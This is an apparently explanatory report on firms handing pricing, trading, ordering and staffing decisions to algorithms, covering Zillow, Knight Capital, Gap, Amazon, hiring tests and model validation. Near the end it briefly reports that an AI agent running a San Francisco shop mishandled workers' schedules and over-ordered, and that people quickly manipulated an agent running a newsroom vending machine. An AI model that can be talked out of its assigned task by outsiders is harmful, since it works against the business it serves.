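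If these figures are right, Zillow gave up most or all of its margin. A firm that makes 5.8% per house keeps roughly 2% if it raises its offers by 4% and loses roughly 2% if it raises them by 8%, even if house prices keep rising as fast as before. The managers had good reason to think their offers were too low on average. But an overlay overrides every offer at once, without using information about any particular house, so it also raised offers that were already too high.

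Zillow also had to renovate the houses it bought. The shareholders allege that it cut the scope of the work and the rates it paid, that contractors began to refuse jobs, and that a backlog of unsold houses built up. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The backlog tied up money and delayed the sales that would have shown whether Zillow was paying too much. In mid-October the company stopped making new offers and blamed a shortage of capacity.

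On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut its workforce by about a quarter. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further loss of $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to finish buying. Since Zillow had already stopped making offers, it had presumably agreed to buy these houses earlier and could no longer easily withdraw. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

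The write-down equals about $31,000 for each house bought in that quarter. According to the lawsuit, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The write-down per house is nearly 8% of that price. In Austin, Texas, Zillow was listing its houses for an average of 7% less than it had paid, according to a Bank of America analysis reported by Fortune (2021). These percentages are close to the alleged overlays, which makes the shareholders' account plausible but does not prove it, because a slowdown after Zillow had bought the houses would have left a similar gap.

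Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, while the shareholders blamed managers who overrode the model and hid that they had done so. Both could be right, because Zillow's forecasts were too low in the spring, and its managers may have corrected them with an increase that made sense only if prices kept rising quickly. On the shareholders' account, the model's own offers would have lost less money than the ones Zillow made, which weakens the case as an example for people who distrust algorithms.

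A court is now unlikely to settle the question. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*), which was about whether it had misled its shareholders, not whether it had priced houses badly. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurers to cover about $48 million, and a judge still had to approve the deal, according to Stempel's French-language report. Opendoor paid $39 million to settle a dispute with investors over what it had told them about its pricing algorithm, and a judge gave final approval in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod*).

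### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Zillow had months to notice that it was overpaying, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroking and trading firm, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The fault was in the execution of trades, not in a forecast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, investigated and set out the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

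Knight used a program called a router to carry out customers' orders. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, the router could split the order into smaller ones and send them to different exchanges. It needed a running count of the shares bought so that it would stop at 10,000. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, relied on this count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

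In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and was activated by the same internal switch. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without the counter, that server kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares.

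212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Its trading moved the prices of some stocks by more than 10%, so other investors paid too much or too little.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Anyone who did read one would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier.

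Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm when a position exceeded one, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

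Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls on the orders leaving its router, firm-wide financial limits that could block orders automatically, and proper procedures for installing software and responding to incidents. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown that something was wrong. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

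In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The router malfunction cost Knight nearly 40 times as much as the $12 million it later agreed to pay to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement, in the first case brought under its market access rule.

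A better forecast would not have helped Knight. A more careful person at the monitoring screen would have helped only if they had the authority to switch off the router and knew when to use it. In default mode, a guardrail needs to be able to block an action before it happens. An automatic limit will sometimes stop legitimate trading, but a firm can estimate the cost of that in advance and set the limit accordingly.

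### Overriding automatic stock orders

Ordering stock commits money in smaller amounts, and the firm usually finds out sooner whether it ordered too much. It also gives researchers many similar decisions to compare. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool that helped decide which products to drop. Overall, the overrides made these decisions significantly less profitable.

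Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, which may not predict its future sales well. Suppose a part fits a car that went on sale two years ago. Few of these cars have needed repairs yet, so the part has sold slowly and the tool may recommend dropping it. A merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road can expect demand to rise. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales records contain most of what she knows.

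A retailer could use this finding to limit overrides to newer products, instead of allowing them for all products or none. The experiment covered only one retailer, though, and products in other trades may not age in the same way.

In another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, store managers often waited when the system recommended an order and ordered when it did not. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

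A manager who delays an order and then enlarges it can run out of stock first and have too much later. Suppose a shop sells ten tins of paint a day and deliveries take three days. The system recommends ordering 70 tins when 30 are left, so that the delivery arrives just as the shelf empties. If the manager waits two days to order, she has only ten tins to cover the three days until delivery, and she loses 20 sales. If she also orders 100 tins instead of 70, the extra 30 arrive too late to prevent the shortage and then take up space and tie up money. She may remember the empty shelf and order even more next time.

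The managers also overrode the algorithm at the wrong times. Their departures from it were worst when it was more precise and following it would have helped most, and they were more likely to comply when it was less precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers call this a "compliance trap". They suggest that managers trust themselves when a decision feels easy and rely on the system when demand is changing and the decision feels difficult, but changing demand is difficult for the algorithm too.

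The car-parts retailer's merchants improved decisions on growing products, where sales histories are short, but the store managers tended to defer to the algorithm where it was weakest. A firm that lets managers override the algorithm therefore cannot assume that they will do so where it is most useful. It might help to tell managers how large the forecast's recent errors have been for each product, so that they know which forecasts to check, but the experiment does not show whether that would work.

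### Lending and investment

A lender faces adverse selection much as Zillow did. If its model underestimates the risk that a borrower will default, the lender will quote her a lower interest rate than a competitor that has judged the risk correctly, and she will probably take the loan. The lender may not discover the mistake for years. A model that has been approving loans for only a year can look successful because most of the bad ones have not had time to fail.

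Research described by Columbia Business School, apparently on car loans, compared local discretion over prices with central optimisation. In the company studied, headquarters set list prices and local staff could adjust them. The researchers estimated that headquarters could have raised the company's actual profit by up to 27% if it had used the same information to calculate a separate optimal price for each market. This supports central pricing, but 27% is the top of the estimated range, and the company did not try the method. The research is also several years old and concerns the price of a deal, not whether to lend.

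It is harder to say how far lenders, asset managers and corporate finance departments let models decide in 2025 and 2026. The surveys by IBM and the European Commission dealt mainly with general operations and staffing, so neither can be used to estimate the share of loans that a bank approves without human review, or the share of a fund's money that a model invests on its own.

Figures on automated trading can also overstate how far investment decisions have been delegated. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012, and its router sent orders without anyone approving each one, but customers had already decided what to buy. Similarly, a fund can automate the execution of all its trades and still have a committee choose every investment. To measure delegation, a survey would have to ask separately who chooses the investment, who sets its size and who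 can stop the order.

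## Allocating labour: hiring, scheduling, dispatch and dismissal

Workers, unlike surplus stock in a storeroom, react to a firm's decisions about them. A cashier whose hours change every week may arrive late, take a second job or resign. These reactions cost the firm money, but a forecast of customer demand does not include them, so a staffing model that relies on the forecast can underestimate the cost of its schedules.

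The OECD defines algorithmic management as software that automates or supports managers' tasks. Its list of 15 uses includes instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to New Stardom's online magazine article *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, the survey reached more than 6,000 firms, and 90% of American and 79% of European companies used such tools.

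Those shares are far higher than the 42% in the European Commission's 2026 survey. The two surveys covered different countries and sizes of firm. The OECD's list also includes tracking working time, so a firm may count as a user without letting software decide anything. Tools that evaluate workers, which can set targets or sanction poor performance, were very common only in the United States.

Managers told the OECD that the tools often improved their decisions and job satisfaction. They also worried that accountability was unclear, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. A manager may think a schedule is good and still be unable to tell a cashier why she has lost her Saturdays. The cashier might also judge the tools differently. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, points out that although 63% of firms said they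 consulted workers about the tools, they mainly consulted managers.

### Ranking applicants

A hiring model predicts something about each applicant, such as how long they would stay in the job. The optimisation is usually simple, because the firm only has to rank the applicants and hire from the top. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the other 450 applicants are rejected by default because of their rank. This can happen even though the process looks like recommendation mode, since the recruiter can still choose someone lower down.

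*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied recruitment at fifteen firms that used the same online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. Its supplier had worked out which answers best predicted later performance, and used them to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating alongside the CV and interview, and could hire whomever they preferred.

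The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Among those who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and the firms paid for training during the first weeks. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. Testing lengthened stays by just over 25%.

The researchers then counted exceptions, cases where a recruiter hired an applicant over one with a better rating. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. Choosing the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The maximum would have been six, if she had hired both yellows over all three greens, so her exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

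A recruiter may make an exception because she learned something in the interview, or because she is biased or mistaken. To distinguish these reasons, Hoffman and colleagues used a model in which the recruiter values each applicant at:

(1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is anything else that sways the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a false impression, and k is the weight she gives b, between zero and one. She will make more exceptions if she has better information about a, which improves her hires, or if k is higher, which makes them worse. If the recruiters who make the most exceptions end up with the worst hires, then bias or error must explain some of those exceptions.

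When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of others at the same location, her hires stayed about 6% less time. The test also lengthened stays less where exceptions were common. The increase was about 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above it.

Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among those who had lost out to a red applicant, greens stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be chance. In the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, exceptions did not produce faster workers, which suggests that recruiters were not trading length of stay for speed.

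This is weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments, because nobody assigned discretion to recruiters at random. The researchers also saw who started work but not who received an offer. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down would therefore appear to have made an exception, even though she had followed the test. The result held when they looked only at applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

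The study does not show that firms should ban exceptions. Some recruiters may have had valuable information, and a firm could cap exceptions instead. The workers did simple tasks alone, so the result may not apply to skilled jobs or teams. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, which gave them little chance to learn from their mistakes. A test's fairness to different groups of applicants is a separate question, which the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* raises about screening software.

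### Why the cheapest schedule is unstable

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how retail chains usually schedule their staff. The chain predicts a store's sales or customer numbers from those of the same week a year earlier, adjusted for trends and the weather, and converts the forecast into hours of work. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among available part-timers. The store manager can then edit the schedule.

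Suppose the coat shop has one full-time worker and two part-timers, and pays each $15 an hour. The model minimises wages while covering the forecast need for staff. In the last column, it must also give each part-timer at least 20 hours a week.

| Week | Staff hours needed | Full-timer | Each part-timer | Each part-timer, with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
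| 3 | 70 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The shop needs two thirds more staff time in the second week than in the first, but each part-timer's hours triple. This happens even if the forecast is perfect, because the full-timer's hours are fixed and only the part-timers' hours change.

Without the minimum, wages over the four weeks come to $4,800. With it, they come to $5,250, because the shop pays for 30 more hours than the forecast requires. A model that counts only wages will never produce the steadier schedule unless someone adds the minimum as a constraint. If the shop takes $40,000 in those weeks and keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales, steadier hours would have to raise sales by nearly 3% to cover the extra wages.

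The shop could instead add a charge for instability to the objective, for example $10 for every hour that a worker's weekly total changes from the previous week. The model would then give each part-timer 25 hours in week 3, because each additional hour costs $15 in wages but saves $20 in charges by reducing both the fall from week 2 and the rise to week 4. It would leave week 1 at ten hours, where an additional hour would save only $10. A charge therefore smooths hours only where it saves more than the added wages, so it doesn't protect the worker's income in every week as a minimum does.

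Using a model to minimise wages also favours short notice. A shop can forecast tomorrow's customer numbers more accurately than those two weeks away, so it wastes fewer hours if it sets the schedule later. Some retailers went further and used on-call shifts, which they could cancel a few hours before the start.

### The trial at Gap

Williams and colleagues tested whether steadier schedules pay for themselves at the American clothing chain Gap. They randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to a package of five practices, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. Gap had just told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the trial measured what the package added to those two changes.

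Managers in the 19 stores tried to keep the start and end times of shifts the same from day to day, and to give each worker the same shifts every week. They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, though not as a firm guarantee. Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also received extra staff at set times when, based on the data, more staff would probably increase sales. The stores did not have to pay for the extra staff from their own budgets.

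The 2018 report gives a 7% rise in median sales. The peer-reviewed paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gives a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% fall in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The 3.3% figure is safer to use because it fits the productivity gain of about 5% that both versions report, and because it includes every store assigned to the package, however fully its manager carried it out. On these figures, stores sold more with less labour, so they did not face the additional wage bill in the coat shop example.

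Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, a summary of the published paper, attributes the gains to greater effort and less lateness. Managers told the researchers that workers with regular shifts could catch the same bus every day. Overall turnover did not change, but fewer experienced workers left. Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) also links inconsistent schedules to lateness and absence.

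The trial cannot show which of the five practices worked. Hours remained very unstable even in the treated stores. The ratio of the typical swing in a worker's weekly hours to her average hours was 0.71 on average, which means a swing of about 14 hours for someone averaging 20. The package reduced this ratio by only 4% for a worker with average experience. Such a small change may not explain the whole gain in sales, and some of the gain could have come from the extra staff, who cost Gap about $31,200.

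Customer demand also explained less of the instability than the coat shop example suggests. Week-to-week changes in the number of customers accounted for only 30% of the variation in Gap's payroll hours. Absences caused some of the rest, but store managers mostly blamed headquarters. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. A constraint in the scheduling software would not have prevented either problem.

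Scheduling software can also perpetuate understaffing. Suppose a store has too few staff one week, so some customers give up waiting and the store sells $8,000 of clothes instead of $10,000. The following year, the software forecasts about $8,000 of sales for that week and schedules staff to match. The forecast may then be accurate because the store is understaffed again.

### When managers change the schedule

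At the start of the trial, Gap's headquarters discouraged managers from changing the software's schedules, and some headquarters staff dismissed the managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling". The managers said the schedules often needed a lot of work. Scheduling took less time once they began to plan around regular shifts and rely less on the software. One manager went from spending three or four hours a week on it to an hour and a half.

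The Gap trial therefore partly tested overriding software with a general rule. Unlike the Zara managers' rule of clearing all the stock, Gap's rule took account of costs that the software left out, such as lateness and the loss of experienced staff, so headquarters could write the rule into the software.

Managers also know things that are harder to turn into a rule. Gap's software treated workers as interchangeable, but a manager knew who was quick at the till and who could find a missing size. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies how managers interact with an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Kwon's dissertation, which includes the study, describes it as an examination of how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool, but this does not mean that the average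 override raises it.

Overrides look better here than in the hiring study, perhaps because the managers' jobs differ. A recruiter meets an applicant briefly and rarely works with her afterwards, whereas a store manager sees the same people every week and finds out the same day whether a schedule worked.

However, Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation that flexibility may be an important source of productivity in shops. That chapter is about Fair Workweek laws, which regulate work schedules. The argument is compatible with the Gap result, because a manager can give people regular shifts and still call for more help when a delivery arrives early, although a strict scheduling constraint could prevent her from doing so.

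### Assigning rides and warehouse stations

Software that assigns rides or tasks works on a much shorter timescale than a weekly schedule. A ride-hailing system predicts how long each driver would take to reach each passenger and chooses the matches that best serve its objective, such as the shortest total wait. Suppose one driver is two minutes from Anna and three from Ben, while another is four minutes from Anna and ten from Ben. The two passengers wait 12 minutes in total if Anna gets the nearest driver, but only seven if she gets the other one.

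Having a person approve each match would defeat the purpose of the system, so dispatch usually runs in default mode. A driver may be able to decline a ride, and managers can change the objective. The example's objective does not include drivers' earnings, so a solution may score very well even if it leaves a driver making long, unpaid trips to collect passengers all day.

Warehouses have a similar problem, but they have a manager on site. Amazon has been testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which checks staffing about every three minutes and suggests moving workers to busier stations, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The account relies on documents that Business Insider saw. Those documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says these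 figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

Some warehouse managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the system off. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of Business Insider's reporting, gives their reasons. The software suggested removing workers after a brief fall in parcel numbers, even though work might return a few minutes later. It also did not distinguish between workers' physical abilities. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall man weighing 113 kilos was better at chasing parcels than a small woman of 67.

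Some managers also wanted to keep more workers in their area to protect its productivity. According to internal documents cited in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, some warehouses had more staff than they needed and hid hours by editing time records. An override can therefore reflect knowledge of a worker, an attempt to hold on to staff, or both. In the hiring study's terms, the manager may have good information about a and also a high k.

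According to the documents, Amazon could not measure an algorithm's accuracy properly unless managers followed it, and stricter enforcement was a goal for 2026. This is partly right, because if managers replace a recommendation before anyone has tried it, the company never finds out how it would have performed. But Amazon could find out without enforcing every recommendation. It could block a random sample of overrides, as Zalando did, and compare how many parcels each group of stations handled. Amazon says that it is testing the tool at a few American sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the documents do not describe the current system.

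In 2019 Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on a staffing program called AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes, BloombergQuint reported. Managers could override it but were mostly told not to, so that the software could learn from its mistakes. A former manager said his team would have done better than the software. Amazon accepted worse results for a while to get better data, and his team had to deal with those results.

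### Discipline and dismissal

A system that flags workers for discipline may measure a worker's speed or errors and compare them with a target, without predicting anything. The firm chooses the target and how many failures lead to a warning or dismissal, and may use a model to set them. A manager can intervene before issuing a notice, and the firm can let the worker challenge it afterwards.

The Japan Times (2022) reported that Gerald Bryson counted thousands of items over three days at an Amazon warehouse in New York and received a written notice for 22 errors. In one case he had recorded 19 products in a bin that held 20. Amazon wrote in the notice that it would dismiss him if this happened six times in a year. It issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices at the warehouse in the year to April 2020, about 36 a day.

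A rule like this can catch careful workers by chance. Suppose a warehouse checks 1,000 equally careful workers once a week, and each has a 5% chance of failing any one check because of a faulty scanner or a badly labelled bin. If six failures in a year mean dismissal, about 45 of them would lose their jobs. A manager who looks at one notice at a time will find each one accurate. To see the problem, she would need to know how often the equipment fails and how many failures to expect from chance alone.

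Software can also take the manager out of the early steps of discipline. An automated system for monitoring work rates at Amazon's Canadian operations can "progress to termination", according to a leaked document reported in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*. Workers told the outlet that often only one or two people met the target. If they are right, nearly everyone qualifies for discipline, and someone other than the system must choose whom to discipline.

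### A shop run by an AI agent

In 2026 the start-up Andon Labs delegated several of these decisions, along with pricing and ordering, to one AI agent, Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company leased a shop in the city for three years and gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. In a blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company wrote that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

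Luna designed the shop, chose the products and set their prices. It also posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. They greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles suppliers and stock, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

The agent soon caused problems with the workers' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) identified candles as one of the products. Andon Labs bears the loss from surplus candles, which use up part of the $100,000, but a scheduling mistake affects two people who have planned their week around it. Luna's goal of making a profit gave it no direct reason to treat scheduling mistakes as more serious.

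Andon Labs limited the harm by not giving Luna control of some matters. Fortune (2026) reported that the company formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Guaranteed pay works like the minimum in the coat shop's schedule, except that Luna cannot remove it. As the legal employer, Andon Labs also has the formal authority to dismiss the workers, whatever Luna recommends. People chose the shop's budget, its goal and the terms on which it employs staff, although Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". His description may be true of the shop's daily running.

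Much of what is known about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which set up the shop as a demonstration. The company has not claimed that the agent is ready to manage a business unaided, and its founders doubted Luna's forecast of a profit within three months. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, people quickly manipulated an agent running a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The shop also provides little evidence of how well an agent chooses staff, because Luna hired only two people. Hoffman and colleagues used about 91,000 hires to study how recruiters' exceptions affected how long workers stayed.

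## What validating a model's decisions involves

Validating a model means deliberately collecting evidence on whether it makes good decisions. A firm has to do this before it hands over a decision and for as long as the model keeps making it. Validation covers the model as a whole, whereas in review a person examines one price or schedule at a time. Firms usually start with the least risky tests, because the later ones expose customers, workers or money to the model's mistakes.

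### Checking the objective

The manager first compares what the firm wants with the formula the model maximises. Given the coat shop's forecasts, a model that maximises total receipts selects a price of $60. But suppose customers return 30% of coats bought at $60 and 10% of those bought at the higher prices, and the dealer buys the returned coats for $20 each.

| Price | Coats sold | Coats customers keep | Receipts after refunds | Value of leftover coats | Total |
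|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 | 27 | $2,700 | $1,460 | $4,160 |
| $80 | 50 | 45 | $3,600 | $1,100 | $4,700 |
| $60 | 90 | 63 | $3,780 | $740 | $4,520 |

After refunds, a price of $80 brings in $180 more than a price of $60. The sales forecast was right at every price, so testing its accuracy would not have found the problem. To find it, someone had to notice that the model's objective left out returns.

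Strange inputs can reveal other faults. If a clerk enters the dealer's price as $200 instead of $20, the model selects $100, because an unsold coat now seems worth more than a sold one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, recommended trying extreme values to find the limits within which a model works (*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2011).

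### Testing on past data

In a back-test, the firm fits the model to older records and compares its forecasts with what happened in a later period not used in the fitting. If the firm set aside random days for testing instead, the model could use Tuesday's sales to work out how busy Monday had been, which it could not do in practice. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter from the American central bank, recommends that the comparison match the model's forecast horizon, so a model that sets prices a week ahead needs a test on weekly forecasts.

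A back-test can check the sales forecast only at the price the shop charged. Likewise, a shop that has always had two people working on Saturday afternoons has no record of a Saturday with three. If the model predicts that a third person would add $400 of sales, the manager can't check that against the records. Counting how often the model's schedules match the manager's past ones doesn't help either, because every improvement on her schedules would count as an error.

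If the manager did add a third person on some Saturdays, she will have chosen the ones she expected to be busy. If the shop sold $6,000 on those days and $4,000 on the others, the third person seems to add $2,000 in sales. But if two people would have sold $5,600 on the busy days, the third added only $400. A statistician can adjust for causes that the shop recorded, such as the weather, but not for a football match that the manager knew about and never wrote down.

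Lenders have an even larger gap in their records, because they know which borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants they rejected would have. If a new model would accept some of those applicants, the lender cannot use its own records to test the prediction that they will repay.

### Running the model without acting on it

The firm can next run the model on live data and record what it would have decided, while people go on making the decisions. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It exposes practical faults that don't appear in tidy historical files, such as stock figures that arrive after the model has run or prices in the wrong currency. If the model would have changed 40,000 prices on its first night, the firm can see this before any customers are affected.

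A silent run can't show how customers would react to the model's price for a coat, because the shop never displays that price. It also doesn't test execution, which is where Knight Capital's fault lay. It works poorly for AI agents too, because an agent's second step usually depends on the response to its first. If the agent drafts an email to a supplier and nobody sends it, the agent gets no reply to act on. A firm can simulate the supplier, but then the test is only as good as the simulation.

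### Randomised trials and held-back groups

A randomised trial makes the decision by chance, so it doesn't depend on the circumstances. The shop could toss a coin every Friday to decide whether a third person works on Saturday. Busy Saturdays then fall into both groups about equally, including those that are busy for reasons nobody recorded. The difference in average sales between the two groups therefore estimates how much the third person adds to sales.

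Chance still produces some difference between the groups, so a small effect takes many observations to detect. For a trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

observations in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Suppose a branch's weekly receipts vary with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the new prices add $200 a week. Each group then needs 16 × 5², or 400, weekly results, such as 40 branches for ten weeks. If the prices add only $100, each group needs 1,600. The formula assumes independent results, but a branch's results tend to be similar from week to week, so a real trial would often need more. What happens in one group must also not affect the other, which is why Zalando randomised clusters of similar products.

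After the trial, the firm can keep a small random group on the old method to check whether the model's advantage lasts once customers are used to the new prices. If a chain of 400 branches holds back 20, and the model is worth $200 per branch each week, the chain gives up $4,000 a week of a possible $80,000. It can compare that with the cost of running a model for years after it has stopped helping.

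Random variation in past decisions also makes old records useful for testing new rules. Suppose a shop charged $60 on a random quarter of 200 days and $80 on the rest, and is now considering charging $60 at weekends and $80 on weekdays. The new rule matches the price charged on about 15 of the 60 weekend days and 105 of the 140 weekdays. If receipts averaged $900 on those weekend days and $500 on those weekdays, the rule would have brought in about $620 a day, weighting weekends at 30% and weekdays at 70% to match their shares of the 200 days. A plain average over the 120 matching days would give only $550, because weekends are underrepresented among them.

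Some decisions are harder to randomise than others. A lender can accept a few randomly chosen applicants from just below its cut-off to see whether they repay, though it will lose money on the bad loans. A warehouse could hardly justify dismissing workers at random to test a disciplinary rule, but it can thoroughly investigate a random sample of disciplinary notices to find out how often a faulty scanner was to blame.

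### Guardrails and monitoring

The firm can use the tests to set guardrails. If a trial covered discounts of up to 25%, the firm can forbid deeper ones until it has tested them. It can rerun the model on data from past months to count how often a limit would have stopped it. It also needs to test the guardrail by entering a forbidden price and checking that the price never reaches the website. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed this kind of test.

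Conditions can change after the model goes into use. The inputs may change, for example when the shop starts selling children's coats, and the firm can see this at once. The relationship between price and sales may also change, perhaps because customers have learned to wait for discounts. The firm can see this only in the results, which can take a week for a coat and years for a loan. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter pointed out that validation matters in good times too, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

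A small error that persists is often more informative than a large error in a single week. Suppose the sales forecast is right on average and its weekly errors have a standard deviation of five coats. By chance alone, the forecast would be at least ten coats too high in about one week in 44, but it would average at least five coats too high in only about one nine-week period in 740. A firm that sets its threshold for action beforehand is less likely to explain away the persistent error.

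### What a clean sample proves

Once the model is running, someone can check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a manager checks 300 randomly chosen decisions, a model that gets 1% of its decisions wrong has about a 4.9% chance of passing without an error, and a worse model has a smaller chance. When a model does pass, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. With no errors found, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

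The total number of decisions hardly affects this calculation, so 300 checks give about the same assurance for 10,000 decisions as for 10 million. But the same error rate produces more wrong decisions when the total is larger. An error rate of 1% across Zalando's roughly 600,000 products would mean about 6,000 wrong prices.

The arithmetic also assumes that the checker recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, 300 clean checks show only that the true error rate is below about 2%. A firm can estimate how many she misses by planting known errors in the sample. Some errors, though, can't be found by inspection. A checker can spot a coat priced at $6 instead of $60, but not one priced at $60 that should have been $65. The firm needs a trial to find errors of that kind.

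A model with a low error rate can still make expensive mistakes. Suppose a model that orders stock makes one disastrous order in every 10,000, at a cost of $50,000, and gets another 1% of orders slightly wrong, at a cost of $2 each. Averaged over all orders, the disastrous ones cost $5 per order and the slightly wrong ones cost 2 cents. A manager who checks 300 orders at random has only a 3% chance of seeing a disastrous one.

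Targeted checks improve those odds. If nine out of ten disasters are among the largest 1% of orders, 300 checks drawn from those orders have a 93% chance of finding at least one. Other good targets are decisions close to a guardrail, products with little sales history, and cases where a separately built model gives a very different answer. Targeted checks can't provide an overall error rate, because the checker has picked unusual cases. They also find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for. A firm therefore needs some random checks as well.

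### Stopping and reversing the system

A firm's plan for switching the model off should name who may do so without asking for approval. The firm can rehearse the plan on a quiet day. If the rehearsal shows that staff no longer know how to set prices by hand, they can practise before the firm has to switch the model off.

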